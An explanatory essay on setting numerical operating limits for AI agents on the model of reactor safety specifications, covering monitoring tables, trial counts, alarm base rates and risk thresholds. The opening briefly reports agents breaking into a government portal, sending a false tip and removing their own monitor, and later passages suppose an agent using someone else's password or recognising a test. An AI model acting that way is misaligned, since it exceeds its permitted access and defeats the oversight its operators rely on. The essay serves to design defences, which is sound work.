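By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Reuters cited a 4 December Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. The Commission could then impose fines or restrict a model's access to the market under the AI Act.

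The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that it therefore does not cover these tests. The exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that breaks into a working government portal is in the real world, but a company could argue that this does not meet the definition because it had intended a contained test and the agent reached real systems by mistake.

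This defence relies on an exemption for work done before a model goes on the market. The exemption fits Anthropic's January incident fairly well, because that involved an early version of a model. But Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025 when it sent the false tip, and OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra when an agent based on it removed the monitor, so the exemption fits those two cases poorly.

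## Can an AI limit be written like a reactor's?

An AI limit can be written like a reactor's if the task is narrow. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a company uses an AI agent to rewrite the software of its booking system. The agent needs to change records to test its work, but only in a test database of made-up customers, not in the live database of real ones. The company writes a specification rather than just telling the agent to leave the live database alone, because agents broke instructions of that kind several times in 2026.

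### A specification for one agent

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Changes made from the agent's machines to any database except the test one |
| Permitted value | Zero |
| Check and interval | A gateway program inspects every command before it runs. Every hour, a second program compares the gateway's record with the logs of all the databases. Every day, and after every update, staff send a forbidden command to an empty decoy database. |

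The action, the deadline and the authority to resume depend on what has gone wrong. They go into a table like the one for a reactor's LCO, with a fourth column for the authority to resume.

| Condition | Required action | Completion time | Who may allow work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The gateway blocks a forbidden command | End the session | Immediately | |
| | Have an engineer read its record | 4 hours | The engineer |
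| B. The gateway blocks three in 24 hours | Stop all sessions and look for the cause | 10 minutes to stop | The head of the database team |
| C. A change reaches another database | Cut the agent's machines off from all databases | 1 minute | |
| | Tell the database's owner | 1 hour | |
| | Restore the records | 24 hours | The owner and a safety reviewer, jointly |
| D. Monitoring is lost: the gateway stops responding, an hourly comparison is missing, or the decoy command gets through | Cut the agent's machines off from all databases | 1 minute | |
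| | Check every change since the last successful test | 24 hours | The safety reviewer, once the gateway has blocked a new decoy command |

The first entry counts changes rather than suspicious behaviour, because everyone who reads the logs can agree on whether a change occurred. It counts them by machine rather than by account, since an agent might find and use someone else's password. The count doesn't use the agent's own report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends monitoring that runs independently of the agent.

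The permitted value is zero because the agent never has a good reason to change another database. Blocked attempts do no harm, so they can serve as action levels. One attempt may come from a slip in a script, but three in a day suggest a fault that affects more than one session. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a similar gap for a hypothetical US government project, whose staff would have to report a dangerous ability well before it reached the level that required a pause.

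The company based its interval and deadlines on how much damage it could repair. The databases accept at most one change a second from the agent's machines. If the gateway fails to stop a series of forbidden changes, the agent can make 3,600 of them before the next hourly comparison and another 60 before staff cut it off. The company can restore 5,000 records a day from backups, so it can meet the 24-hour deadline. If the agent could make ten changes a second, the company would have to compare the logs about every seven minutes.

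People who rely on the agent's work have a reason to restart it early, so after an actual breach, the owner of the damaged database and a reviewer from outside the agent's team decide whether it can restart. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any staff member halt a training run, require more senior approval the longer the halt lasted, and leave the restart to a board of technical experts. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts some risk that an insider might halt work as sabotage, and relies on the senior approvals to limit it.

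Condition D covers the loss of monitoring. The connection to the databases closes automatically unless the monitoring system renews it every minute, so the deadline holds even if nobody is awake. Lost monitoring needs its own condition because a general risk score could hide it. If lost monitoring scored 3 points, two other warning signs scored 2 and 1, and the agent stopped at 4, the agent would keep working unmonitored as long as neither of the other signs appeared. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, tested a weighted score of this kind on synthetic cases, and it let through 56 of the 63 cases it should have blocked. Adjusting the score afterwards fixed this, but Zabolotnii proved that, under simple conditions, a score matches a set of mandatory checks only if every warning sign reaches the threshold by itself.

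### How many clean trials are enough?

The gateway blocks forbidden commands but doesn't show how often the agent will try them. Suppose the company will accept an attempt in at most 1 in 10,000 sessions. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no attempts in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company wants to rule out every rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time:

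(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces this *rule of three* through emergency medicine and other fields where people have to judge a risk before they have seen it happen. Under the rule, a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 trials with no attempts. A single attempt in those trials raises the upper bound to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the company would then need about 47,000 trials in total, with no second attempt, to meet the limit.

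Smaller tests establish much less. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 clean trials are enough to support a failure limit of 1 in 100. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is therefore large enough for that limit but almost useless for rarer failures. If someone thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean result on all 520 prompts lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%.

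The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, which may not hold if the agent recognises the test.

Better tests can reduce the number. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a test provokes harmful behaviour in 90% of attempts if the model is unsafe and 10% if it is safe. One clean result then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 ordinary prompts would in a case like the one above. The company could try such a test by taking the test database offline and leaving a password for a copy of the live one in plain view. But it would need to know the two percentages, which it could estimate only by running the same test on agents it already knew to be safe or unsafe.

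A model update makes the earlier count doubtful, because the trials tested a different system. Suppose the company runs 5,000 sessions a month and its supplier updates the model every month. At best, live use can then show that the current version's rate is below about 6 in 10,000. The Singapore Consensus points out that even without an update, an agent that keeps a memory between sessions may drift from the behaviour its developers approved. The company can still treat the old trials as a reason to expect good behaviour, but it should restrict an updated agent's permissions, for example by having a person approve each change, until the agent has passed new trials.

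### Nine true alarms among a thousand

The gateway can compare the address in a command with a list, so it rarely gives a false alarm. Many other limits require a monitor that judges behaviour, such as an AI model that checks an agent's records for signs of deception. Suppose ten sessions in a million contain a breach, and the monitor catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Sessions | Flagged |
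|---|---|---|
| With a breach | 10 | 9 |
| Without a breach | 999,990 | About 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | About 1,009 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. If staff need 15 minutes to check each one, checking them all takes about 250 hours, and the monitor still misses one breach in ten. That failure rate would also place it low on the scale of *safety integrity levels*, which rates safety functions by how often they fail when needed. On the version reproduced in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025), the lowest level allows failure in 1–10% of cases and the highest in no more than 0.01%.

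The company cannot shut down the whole service at every alarm. At 10,000 sessions a day, that would mean about ten shutdowns a day, nearly all of them needless. Graded action levels avoid this by matching the cost of the response to the strength of the evidence:

- **One alarm** pauses only the session concerned. A pause is cheap and easy to reverse, so it doesn't matter much that most alarms are false.
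- **A confirmed alarm** stops all similar sessions. Suppose a second, independent check recognises 90% of the true alarms and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. About eight true alarms and ten false ones remain, so 45% of the confirmed alarms are real.
- **Twenty alarms in a day** also stop all similar sessions, even if nobody has confirmed any of them. With an average of ten a day, chance alone would rarely produce so many. This level can reveal a fault that an update has spread to many sessions.

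The second check rejects about one of the nine true alarms, so the paused session should stay paused until a person has looked at it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also favours graded evidence and *persistence thresholds*, which require a sign to last or recur before an agent loses authority. These thresholds suit ambiguous behaviour, but a write to the live database should trigger action the first time it happens.

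### Proposals for numerical risk limits

The database limit is easy to state because a breach is easy to define. A limit on the risk of an epidemic or a large cyberattack is much harder to state, but several groups have argued that AI needs one.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) made an early case for *risk thresholds*, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm rather than a model's abilities. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. UK nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth.

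A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. It also lets people compare different dangers in the same unit. But it gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, and estimates of AI risk are unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and not basing any decision on risk thresholds alone.

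*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) argues for acting sooner, with "good, not perfect" thresholds that include a margin of safety and are set by a range of groups, not just developers. It also covers harms that build up gradually, such as large-scale discrimination. A provisional limit is better than none if people treat it as provisional. But the size of its margin is still a guess, because nobody has measured the errors it has to cover, which engineers do when they choose a trip setpoint.

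Khlaaf and West object more strongly to who sets the limits. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who held that in a democracy technical experts should estimate a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. In their view, AI developers have taken over that decision, used the idea of an arms race to justify weaker limits, and borrowed terms such as "safety case" without the substance. A traditional safety case shows that a system, in a particular use, meets a limit set elsewhere. The article is mainly about military AI, but its argument about who should set limits applies more widely, and a government could act on it without better estimates of risk.

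Developers have not adopted numerical limits of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance fully in numbers, because the framework gives a rough size for severe harm but no probability.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, show what a number would involve. They propose common minimum limits for all developers and calculate the expected harm from each type of attack:

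expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 100,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success causes $50,000 in harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If an AI model raises the attempts to 150,000 and the success rate to 3%, the harm rises to $225 million, so the model adds $125 million. Restricting the model to vetted users might reduce the added harm to a fifth, or $25 million. A limit on added harm could therefore allow a restricted release but not a public one.

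The method is clear, but its inputs rest on weak evidence. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion a year in harm from cybercrime worldwide, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and call their other values illustrative. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number. For AI that automates AI research, they suggest measuring whether progress has broken its previous trend, which avoids estimating harm.

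Live measurements could improve such estimates after release. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes systems in which monitoring triggers a new safety evaluation when conditions change. The safety performance indicators used for automated vehicles have a similar purpose. But *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating how well safety-related AI components perform, notes that monitors usually report only whether a system has broken a rule, not how likely it is to fail. A month without alarms is therefore not enough to quantify the risk. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) says that monitoring after release is necessary but can't replace other evidence.

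### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that software is hard to detect and control, that private companies lead its development, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the fields differ, because it supplies concepts and shows which policies would fail. Much of the dispute is about weapons, treaties and international agencies. Only one of the review's four groups of works is about domestic safety regulation, the part relevant to operating limits, and Hatz found that group fairly optimistic.

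Four objections apply to operating limits in particular.

**No settled theory links a measurement to harm.** *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that nuclear engineers can specify and bound the ways a plant may fail, whereas a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings. A test score shows that a model has an ability, but the harm also depends on who uses it and how well the targets defend themselves. The estimates in a risk model may also depend on one another, and ten estimates form 45 pairs, but most current models assume that all of them are independent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds no stable scientific consensus. This objection holds against any precise limit on catastrophic risk, but it does little to weaken the database limit, because the company decided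 what counts as a breach and doesn't have to predict an epidemic.

A reactor may run for decades with much the same core design, while an AI supplier may replace a model within months. Test results for AI systems therefore stay useful for less time, as the arithmetic above shows. Limits are still worth setting, but each update is a reason to repeat the tests and reduce permissions.

One objection to writing AI limits like a reactor's is that misuse is deliberate, and attackers search for gaps in the safeguards. If a safeguard fails at random in 1 of 10,000 attempts, an attacker who makes 30,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once, and can then reuse whatever worked. A failure rate measured in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to security. Developers can respond by testing with skilled attackers, counting attempts per attacker as well as per session,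 and relying where possible on permissions that no wording can change. These measures help, but they don't produce a reliable probability of attack, so the objection remains strong for limits on misuse.

**Stopping may do harm.** A hospital that relies on an agent to order medicines could run short if the agent stops. Nuclear plants face the same problem, as the concern about the grid at Millstone showed. The remedy is to design the safe state before the service starts. The hospital could let the agent finish orders that a pharmacist has approved, block new ones, and keep enough staff to take over. If there is no safe way to stop the agent, the hospital depends on it too much. In the test database example, stopping only causes a delay.

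### Which entries need a theory of failure?

The objections weaken some of the six items much more than others.

| Item | Does it need a theory of how harm occurs? | What else can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Yes, unless the measured event is itself the breach | A clear definition of the breach |
| Permitted value | Yes, for anything other than a simple ban | A provisional value with an expiry date |
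| Check and interval | No | How fast the system changes, and how much undetected damage staff could repair |
| Action | No | A safe state that staff have tested |
| Deadline | No | How fast the system can act, and how long people need to respond |
| Authority to resume | No | A decision about who is independent enough |

A theory would improve the last four items too, but developers don't need to wait for one. Nuclear plants set many deadlines by judgement, and an AI developer can do the same if it measures the speeds involved.

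The action needs the most caution of these four, because a prescribed response can make things worse, as the shutdown at Chernobyl probably did. Similarly, an agent that loses its connection halfway through changing a set of linked records could leave them in a worse state than before. The company can check for this by cutting the agent's connection partway through a task in the test database.
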